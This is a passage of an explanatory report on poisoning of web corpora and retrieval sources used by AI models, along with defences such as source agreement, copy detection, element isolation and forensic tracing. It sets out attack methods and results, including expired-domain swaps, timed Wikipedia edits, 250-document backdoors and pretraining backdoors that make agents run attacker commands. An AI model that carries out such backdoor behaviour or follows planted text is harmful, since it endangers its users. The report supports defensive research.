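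Popularity matters less for individual pages. Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, described how the crawler picks new addresses using both ranking signals and a random factor, with a limit for each host or domain that depends on its rank. Some addresses come from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers, so a page may enter the crawl even if no other site links to it. Common Crawl also notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts, because the crawler obeys sites' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers.

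A page is more likely to enter the archive if its domain is well linked, even if the page itself has few visitors. The number of links to a page also poorly predicts whether a quality filter will later keep it.

### How much do the filtered corpora overlap?

The text in these corpora comes from a very large number of sites. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted the domains in a sample of Common Crawl containing 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 18,500 domains, or 0.13% of the total, had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. These counts don't show how much of the text came from the larger domains.

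In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied two quality filters to the same 2021 crawl, one from DCLM and one from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. The blog host wordpress.com supplied the most documents to both selections, but only 0.8% of FineWeb-Edu's and 1.2% of DCLM's. In the Chrome browsing data, the leading site had 17% of page loads. Training text is thus much less concentrated than people's browsing, although several of its largest sources, including WordPress, Medium and Stack Exchange, publish text written by their users.

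Of the 1,000 domains that supplied the most documents to FineWeb-Edu's selection, 368 were also in the top 1,000 for DCLM's. The documents overlapped less, with only 10.1% of the 11.4 million that the filters picked between them appearing in both selections. DCLM's selection included 22% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu's, and FineWeb-Edu's included 16% of those in DCLM's. Both shares are roughly twice what they would be if the filters chose independently. FineWeb-Edu's filter scores educational value, while DCLM's favours text that resembles answers to instructions or popular explanations on Reddit.

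A bad page in one of these selections would therefore usually be missing from the other. However, the comparison covers only one crawl, and the finished corpora combine many crawls.

Whole corpora in other languages overlap considerably. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) combined public corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and looked for near-duplicate documents. More than 40% of the Arabic tokens were duplicates between sources. The table shows how much text remained after they removed the duplicates, and how much of it came from more than one corpus.

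| Language | Tokens after removing duplicates | In two or more corpora | In exactly two | In exactly three | In four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 177.8 billion | 54.1 billion (30%) | 28.9 billion | 16.4 billion | 8.4 billion |
| Turkish | 167.6 billion | 56.0 billion (33%) | 26.0 billion | 14.3 billion | 15.2 billion |
| Hindi | 76.2 billion | 27.1 billion (36%) | 10.9 billion | 8.0 billion | 7.0 billion |

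Part of this overlap is by design, because CulturaX includes text from another of the corpora, the multilingual version of C4. Some corpora share little with the rest. ArabicWeb24, for example, kept 93.8% of its documents after duplicates were removed across the corpora.

Alrashed and Orabona treat overlap as a sign of quality, since several teams chose to keep the same text, and models trained on the shared text did well in their tests. Overlap is weaker evidence that the text is safe, because teams that filter the same crawl can all keep the same well-written false page.

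### Two routes into a dataset

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed two ways for an outsider to get chosen content into a training dataset (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*). Both exploited the time between someone checking the content and someone copying it.

One attack affects collections of captioned images. Maintainers often distribute these as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. If a domain expires in the meantime, its new owner can swap the images. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. In a simulation on a private copy, changing 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

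Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from snapshots that the site publishes on a regular schedule. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict roughly when the snapshot process would copy each article. A bad edit made shortly before then could remain in the snapshot even if editors soon removed it from the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although blocks and limits on rapid editing would probably lower the figure. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%.

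The researchers changed no live images or articles. They also checked two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the first method, and found none.

Six of the datasets later added cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed, and the researchers added hash checking to the most popular download tool. But hashes also reject files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot process.

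Neither method covers most of the text in today's corpora. Common Crawl stores the text of pages, not just their addresses, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

### Why does the number of documents matter?

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption made them seem harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025).

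Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Here the trigger was a phrase, and the behaviour was to produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

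If the attack had needed 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have had to plant about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. One person could publish 250 documents. If the number needed stays nearly constant, a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant them.

Unpopular pages can also be dangerous when models are trained on them. A page's influence in live reading depends on how many agents open it, but in training, a page that nobody visits can count as much as a newspaper's front page if each enters the corpus once. The effect of planted documents depends on how many enter the corpus and whether they teach the same behaviour, so thousands of unrelated errors on obscure pages wouldn't add up in the same way.

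The small overlap between corpora offers little protection against a batch of planted pages. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps about 8% of the text it examines, and DCLM's keeps about 11%. If 3,100 planted pages entered the crawl and passed each filter at the average rate, about 250 would end up in FineWeb-Edu and 340 in DCLM. Most of the planted pages in one corpus would differ from those in the other, but both corpora would contain enough of them.

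The experiment has important limits. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so no filter had a chance to remove them. Producing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn and of limited use to an attacker. In smaller tests, they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, but the effect slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. They also taught models to comply with harmful requests, but only by poisoning fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples that developers use after the main training. Outsiders on the web have much less access to fine-tuning data.

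### Can the same method make an agent run commands?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to work as agents that type commands into a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the models run a program of the attacker's choice.

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each went through four stages of training:

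1. Pretraining, in which the model learned from 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. The planted documents made up at most 0.1% of this text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from examples of instructions and good responses.
3. Preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse responses.
4. Reinforcement learning, in which it practised command-line tasks that a program could check.

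The data for the last three stages were clean. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a type of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The table shows the results after all four stages, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

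| Model size | Natural trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the share of prompts for which the model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, so they are higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A rate of 92.7% implies an average chance per attempt of at least 8%, and a rate of 10.5% implies at least 0.35%. Even 8% would be serious for an agent that many people use every day.

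Later training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, with the natural trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The 92.7% result came from about half a million documents, not 250, because that is how many make up 0.1% of the corpus at the document length used in this study. With only 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts with the planted trigger, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of text therefore reliably produced gibberish in the Souly study but had only a weak effect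 on commands in this one.

Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size. This is plausible, but they are extrapolating from three small models, all trained on the same amount of text. The study therefore can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

Agents could also encounter the planted trigger while browsing. If many agents ran on a model poisoned through thousands of obscure pages, someone could activate the backdoor by putting the trigger on a popular page those agents often read. The page wouldn't need to contain any instructions, because the model would have learned the behaviour in training.

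### Does planted text get through the filters?

Planted text can affect a model only if it gets past the filters applied before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments on public web pages would do so. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced the comments in stored copies with planted text, and then applied the steps used to build Dolma 3.

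| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The document passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Extraction and filtering removed about 96% of planted comments. But just 7.2% of documents with ordinary comments passed the final filters, so the planted text made only a small difference. Removing duplicate documents didn't change the result, probably because each comment was on a different page.

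At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, and most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts on pages that the crawler then collected. The real number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and so didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would stop.

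Even then, 250 comments might not be enough. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but that comparison assumes someone plants text on every page with comments.

This kind of attack did not work through advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page before the browser loads its advertisements, so their text never enters the archive.

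Many developers now also have a model rewrite web text before training. Su and colleagues' Nemotron-CC dataset contains 1.9 trillion tokens of such text, which they did not check for accuracy. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and similar oddities but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text favouring one of two competing brands. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the promoted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of how to respond to users), the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models retained less of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for commands. One possible reason is that later training includes many ordinary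 answers, which can dilute a general preference, but almost never includes the trigger for a backdoor.

### Undisclosed data and missing cases

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agents run on models trained on Common Crawl. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no details in its GPT-4 report of how it built the dataset. For the open-weight models it released in 2025, OpenAI said little more than that they were trained on trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

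Large companies also run their own crawlers and filters, so Graf and colleagues' estimate may not apply to their models. Keeping the filters secret makes it harder for an attacker to design text to get past a particular one, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether poison got through. Models trained on separate crawls can still share contamination, because two companies' crawlers can copy the same bad page if it stays online long enough.

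There is no confirmed case of someone poisoning a widely used model through a web corpus on a large scale. Carlini and colleagues knew of none in 2023, and the two 2026 studies describe none. The Pravda network is a suspected attempt, but the chatbot tests don't show that its articles changed any model through training.

The lack of cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult, though it would be stronger evidence if the attacks were easy to notice. Anyone who knows the subject can spot a false claim in a chatbot's answer, but a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses the trigger.

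### How hard is the damage to repair?

Planting text for agents to read live suits an attacker who wants a quick result, such as influencing purchases during a sale. An attack through training data takes months to have an effect, and the attacker can't control which crawl collects the text, whether filters keep it or when a company releases the model. A false claim about current events may be out of date by then, but a backdoor's trigger can still work years later.

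Text can enter a model years after a site's owner deleted it because corpora reuse old crawls. Nemotron-CC combines 99 crawls from 2013 to mid-2024, so a developer who uses it today may train a model on text that was deleted in 2014.

Cleaning a live page takes one edit, but once it has been crawled, someone also has to remove the text from the archive and from each corpus built on it, and developers may already have their own copies. Even removal from the archive can be hard to confirm. In 2023 the *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove 16 million articles, and Common Crawl appeared to comply. According to Stoltz and colleagues, *The Atlantic* investigated in 2025 and reported that many *Times* articles still seemed to be in the archive.

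Retraining a model from scratch after it has learned from the text is expensive, and in the two backdoor studies, further training on clean data removed the backdoors slowly at best.

Errors that a model learns in training are also harder to trace. An AI search answer usually cites pages, so someone who spots an error can often find the page it came from and report it. An error from training comes with no citation, and the text that caused it may be spread over hundreds of documents among billions.

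## Which measures limit the reach of a contaminated page?

Defenders can act at the site that hosts a page, the search service that selects it, or the agent that reads it. They can also act after someone discovers the contamination. Cleaning the page protects every agent that later reads it live, but only the site can do this, so the companies that run agents have to rely on the other measures.

### Guarding the most-read pages first

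Research on epidemics gives a strong reason to protect hubs first. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an infection that members of a network could catch repeatedly. In a network where everyone had about six links, immunizing a random 38% of members stopped the infection. In a network with large hubs, random immunization had to cover nearly everyone to stop it, but immunizing about 16% was enough when the best-connected members came first. On a map of the internet with 6,313 nodes, immunizing a random quarter cut the infection by less than half, while immunizing a very small share of the best-connected nodes ended it.

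This result applies to web pages if agents write to the pages they read, because contamination can then spread from page to page. In the earlier Zipf example, a million agents each read 20 pages a day from a pool of a million. Contamination kept spreading if the product of the two transmission rates, each divided by its recovery rate, exceeded one in 3.2 million. The table shows how guarding pages changes this threshold.

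| Guarded pages | Bad text blocked on them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 100 random pages | All | About 1 in 3.2 million |
| The 100 most-read | 90% | 1 in 330,000 |
| The 100 most-read | All | 1 in 19,000 |
| The 4,800 most-read | All | 1 in 400 |

Fully protecting the top 100 pages makes spread about 165 times harder. Protecting pages at random would have the same effect only if it covered about 994,000 of the million pages. But if the protection on the top 100 lets through a tenth of the contaminated text, spread becomes less than 10 times harder. *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks* (2011) similarly found that, in networks whose members have many links in both directions, protecting hubs fails unless it makes them fully immune.

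Most contamination found so far stays where someone put it, which makes the benefit of guarding popular pages simpler to calculate. The top 100 pages in the example receive 36% of all reads, so if bad text lands on pages at random, guarding them completely cuts exposure by 36%. An attacker who wants the largest audience is left with the 101st page, which gets 0.07% of reads, compared with 6.9% for the top page.

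Hubs are hard to find in practice. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) points out that targeted protection needs information about the whole network, which is often unavailable. No company can see everything that every agent reads, and a page can be a hub for only one question. A search company can at least track which pages it supplies most often and scan its index for pages engineered to be hubs.

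### Delays and dataset safeguards

A site can hold posts from new accounts until someone has reviewed them. This delays honest newcomers and gives the site more work. Most of the sites that Liu and colleagues tested publish posts within minutes or without visible review. Holding new accounts' posts also would not stop sellers who use established accounts, as the vendor in the $14 purchase did. Liu and colleagues suggest looking instead for sudden changes in an account's subject, near-identical posts on several sites and closely timed publication. They have not tested how many bad posts this would catch, or how many honest posts it would flag by mistake.

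The evidence for delays is stronger for Wikipedia's snapshots, where an attacker can make a bad edit just before an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours so that attackers couldn't predict when each one would be copied. Editors of the English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so they would usually remove a single badly timed edit before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the random order would protect 89.5% of articles, provided that the attacker didn't keep restoring the edit from other accounts.

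Another proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the hold would leave a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot. The data would be a day older, which matters little for training. Rarely edited articles and languages with few moderators would benefit least.

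For datasets that list web addresses, hashes of the files stop later substitutions but also reject harmless changes. Looser hashes that tolerate resizing would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can alter an image without changing such a hash. Hashes also can't be used to tell whether the original was clean, and Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

### More sources, older pages

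A search service could limit how much of an answer comes from any one site. Liu and colleagues suggest this limit but haven't tested it. Such a limit could make answers worse for narrow questions that only a few specialised sites cover.

Spreading reads over more sources limits the reach of each one, but it can also raise an agent's chance of reading a contaminated page. If 1% of pages are contaminated, an agent that reads three pages has a 3% chance of reading at least one contaminated page, and an agent that reads nine has an 8.6% chance. Reading more pages therefore makes an agent less safe if one contaminated page is enough to mislead it.

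Reading more pages lowers the risk if the agent accepts only what most of them support. The chance that at least two of three independent pages are bad is 0.03%, and the chance that at least five of nine are bad is about one in 80 million. The second figure depends heavily on the pages being independent. Source diversity therefore helps individual agents mainly when they also compare the sources.

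Services can also hold back very new pages. A one-day hold would have prevented the citation that appeared within an hour of the $14 purchase, but it would also hide a product recall on the day people most need it. A hold helps only if somebody finds and removes the bad text before it ends. All 27 articles in the planted-post experiment stayed online until Liu and colleagues deleted them on day 11, so a week's hold would probably only have delayed their citations.

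### How does agreement between sources work?

Suppose an agent finds five pages about when a bridge opened. Three good pages give 1932 and two bad ones give 1957. If the agent takes the majority answer, it chooses 1932. With n pages, of which k are bad, it chooses the good answer as long as k is less than n/2 and the good pages agree. Three bad pages out of five would therefore decide the answer.

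Real pages rarely give neat one-word answers, so a program has to work out which ones conflict. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, did this in four steps:

1. A language model answers the question from each page separately, so a bad page can't influence how the model reads the others. Pages that don't answer the question drop out.
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
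3. The program finds the largest group of pages with no contradictions between them. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The language model writes the final answer from that group alone.

Shen and colleagues tested the method by adding hidden instructions to one of ten retrieved pages. The table shows the share of 100 questions answered correctly.

| Model and method | No attack | Bad page ranked first | Bad page ranked tenth |
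|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, agreement | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, agreement | 70% | 68% | 60% |

The method reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. With ten pages, it raised Mistral-7B's median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mostly because the model had to read each page separately. The tests used small, older models, so the results may differ for current agents.

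The limit of one half applies to the pages that answer the question, and there may be few of them. In the three question sets Shen and colleagues used, only 19% to 31% of retrieved pages contained the correct answer word for word. If three of ten pages contain it, three bad pages are enough for a tie. When Shen and colleagues used only pages with answers and attacked four out of ten, Mistral-7B still got about 52% right, compared with about 26% with RobustRAG, an earlier method that combines keywords from the separate answers.

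Trusting higher-ranked pages is also a weakness. In a version that sampled from 50 pages, the contaminated page entered the chosen group for 61% of questions when it ranked first, but for less than 1% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching first place is hard, but this is doubtful for shopping questions because Luo and Chen found that at least half of the top results were on sites where any account holder can publish.

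Later tests also tend to stay well below the limit. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and poisons 20% of them, rounded down to one. An attacker who can buy 13 posts for $14 may plant more than one poisoned text.

### Copies that look like independent sources

Relying on majority agreement among pages works only if the pages are independent sources. A false report that appears on three sites may still have a single origin.

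Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. This is a low estimate because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. In a smaller set sorted by cause, most of the copying came from agency stories and sharing between papers with the same owner.

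They then gave language models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reprints from different outlets. In some cases, they added a note that all the reprints came from one story. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
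| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted many claims that came with a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

Simple counting rules did badly in a simulated stream of news. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of true claims. A rule that required two separate sources still accepted 57% of copied lies. Its copy detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies, but if an attacker sends ten, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10) that the detector misses at least one, which then looks like a second source.

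Removing detected copies and having a model judge the rest worked better. The share of copied lies accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. But the detector compared wording, and it detected none of the articles that language models had rewritten.

A second detector compared the names, dates and figures in two reports, because rewriting tends to preserve them. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, but only 17% of cases in which journalists had worked from the same source and added their own details. In a test on real articles with false claims inserted, phi4's acceptance rate for the claims was 57% to 67% without the detectors. Using both detectors cut it to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. No method that looks for copying can catch separate sites that agree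 to publish the same lie in their own words.

Having several agents read the same page doesn't solve the problem either. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that a model made related errors when it read the same document repeatedly, so ten readings are less reliable than ten independent checks. The study used one small model and artificial company memos.

### Lists of approved sites

A company can also restrict its agents to sites that it has checked, or to publishers that it pays for content. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared approved articles with the open web as sources for an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the answers from the open web and 6% of the answers from approved articles. They could fault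 approved articles only for being out of date, so the gap isn't a fair measure of trustworthiness.

The service answered 91.5% of questions when it used the web but only 48.5% when it used the approved articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013. When the approved articles covered a question, the answers were about as accurate as those from the web.

Software has to enforce such a list. When Einarsson and colleagues gave the model a list of preferred sites without enforcing it, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%.

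An approved list of sites lowers an agent's chance of reading a bad page but concentrates reading on fewer sites. Suppose a million agents each read 20 pages a day. On the open web, they spread their reads evenly over 100,000 sites, each with a 0.1% chance of showing bad text on a given day. The approved list contains 50 sites, each with a 0.01% chance. For simplicity, a site that shows bad text shows it on every page all day.

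| | Open web | One shared list of 50 | Five separate lists of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a bad site | Practically all | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| Agents exposed on such a day | About 20,000 | 332,000 | 66,000 |
| Average agents exposed per day | About 20,000 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

The shared list of approved sites cuts average exposure by more than 90%. But on the rare day when an approved site is contaminated, a third of all agents read bad text, about 17 times as many as on a normal day on the open web. If five companies of equal size each used a different list, contamination would occur more often but reach a fifth as many agents each time, so average exposure would stay the same.

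The list lowers the average number of bad reads only because the approved sites are safer. If they were as likely to fail as any others, the same number of bad reads would occur in fewer, larger events. The example also assumes the worst case, in which a failure contaminates every page on a site. If the bad text were on only one of 10,000 equally read pages, a failure would produce about 40 bad reads. A changed page template or a shared news feed is much closer to the worst case.

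News agencies make the approved sites less independent than assumed in the table. Most publishers on a list may carry the same agency's stories, so one false story could appear on dozens of approved sites at once. Checking each publisher's reputation wouldn't reveal this shared source.

### What can the agent do?

Agents often receive a page as plain text or a screenshot, which hides where each part came from. An advertisement and the shop's own checkout button can then look equally trustworthy. Keeping the page's structure lets software detect text that people can't see. Models also followed fewer hidden instructions when they received the HTML.

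Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, goes further with a system called INTACT, which limits what an agent can do even if a page has fooled it:

1. It records who created or changed each element of the page, such as a heading, link or form field.
2. It shows the model one element at a time, together with the user's task and the steps already chosen.
3. It allows only actions that the element itself supports. A heading can't submit a form, whatever its text says.
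4. It asks the user before acting on anything that came from an outside party, such as an advertiser.

Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey them, to test what a fooled agent could still do. An ordinary agent that saw the whole page planned the attacker's action in 73.1% of cases. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planning stage, and those could only produce a request for the user's consent.

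Isolating elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks and added delay. About one normal task in ten would have prompted a request for consent, and people who see many such requests may start approving them without reading them. Because the model processes one element at a time, it also can't compare prices across a page, which is a large part of what people want from a shopping agent.

INTACT trusts whatever the site itself delivers. If a shop stores customer reviews on its own server, it would treat a malicious review as the shop's own text. The review still couldn't direct the agent to a button elsewhere on the page, but the agent might click a link inside the review without asking. INTACT also does nothing about false claims, which can mislead an agent without making it take any forbidden action.

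Limits on agents' actions reduce the harm from each exposure to a contaminated page, but they don't reduce the page's reach, since just as many agents read it. They can also stop contamination from spreading to other pages, because agents that can't post or edit after reading untrusted text can't pass it on. But this restriction hinders useful agents that answer forum questions or maintain shared documents.

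### After an incident

Once someone reports a wrong answer, the operator of a RAG system can search for the text that caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with the texts that rank highest for the question and works down in small groups, checking whether each group makes the model repeat the wrong answer. The method then scores each text by how closely it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards that answer. It identified the planted texts with high accuracy in tests of 15 attacks, including one on a collection of 16.7 million texts.

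RAGForensics, the method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), repeats the search and removes bad texts until none remain among the top results. The method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) locates the exact words responsible for an error, so an operator could keep the rest of the page. Both methods depend on someone noticing the error. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) can look for planted answers before anyone complains.

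All four trace an answer back to a text. To limit the damage, a company also has to find every other agent that read that text. This requires a record of each read, with the address, the time and a hash of the text the agent received. The hash is needed because an agent that visited the same address an hour earlier may have received a clean page. At 100 bytes per read, a million agents reading 20 pages a day would produce only two gigabytes of records daily. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since the records would show what people had asked their agents to look up.

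The operator must then clear copies of the text from search indexes, caches and agents' memories. Suppose a crawler copies a page once a day and a bad edit lasts 100 seconds. The crawler has about one chance in 864 of catching the edit, but if it does, the index supplies the bad text for a day, 864 times as long as the live page did. The average exposure is the same as if agents had read the live page, but it is concentrated in rare, day-long events. Fetching the page again as soon as its owner reports a repair would shorten them.

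Outsiders can only ask for a contaminated page to be removed. Liu and colleagues could delete their own posts but not the copies on other servers, and they had to send removal requests for the vendor's posts.

### Can popularity protect a page?

Popular pages have more readers who can notice a problem, and their owners have more reason to pay for security. In their scan, Khodayari and colleagues found fewer hidden instructions on the most popular sites. Contamination is also easier to repair when it is on one page, because a single correction protects every agent that reads the page, even if there are a million of them. Correcting the same false claim on 10,000 small sites would take 10,000 corrections.

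Whether faster repair outweighs a popular page's larger audience depends on how much faster it is and how much more bad text the page attracts. If a page gets a million reads a day and its editors remove bad text after two minutes, each bad edit produces about 1,400 exposures. If the same million reads were spread evenly over 10,000 pages that took two hours to repair, a bad edit to one page would produce only about eight exposures, but one bad edit to every page would produce about 83,000 in total.

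In this example, editors repair the popular page 60 times as fast as a small page, so concentration reduces exposure as long as the popular page attracts fewer than 60 times as many bad edits as each small page. If attackers chose pages in proportion to traffic, it would attract 10,000 times as many, and concentration would greatly increase exposure.

On Wikipedia, editors undid low-quality edits to election articles about 40 times as fast in the English edition as in the smaller Hindi edition. They took only about twice as long to correct subtle false claims in less prominent articles as in prominent ones. Popularity would then protect against such claims only if prominent articles attracted fewer than twice as many of them, which seems unlikely if the people who plant them want readers.

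Typical repair times can also make popular pages look safer than they are. Editors remove half of the vandalism on the English Wikipedia within about five minutes, but the average repair time is 2.5 hours because some vandalism lasts for days. If every article had the same traffic, exposures would depend on the average, and an estimate based on five minutes would be 30 times too low. The gap would be smaller if slow repairs are mostly on little-read articles, as they may be, but one slow repair on a very popular page could expose more agents than thousands of quick ones.
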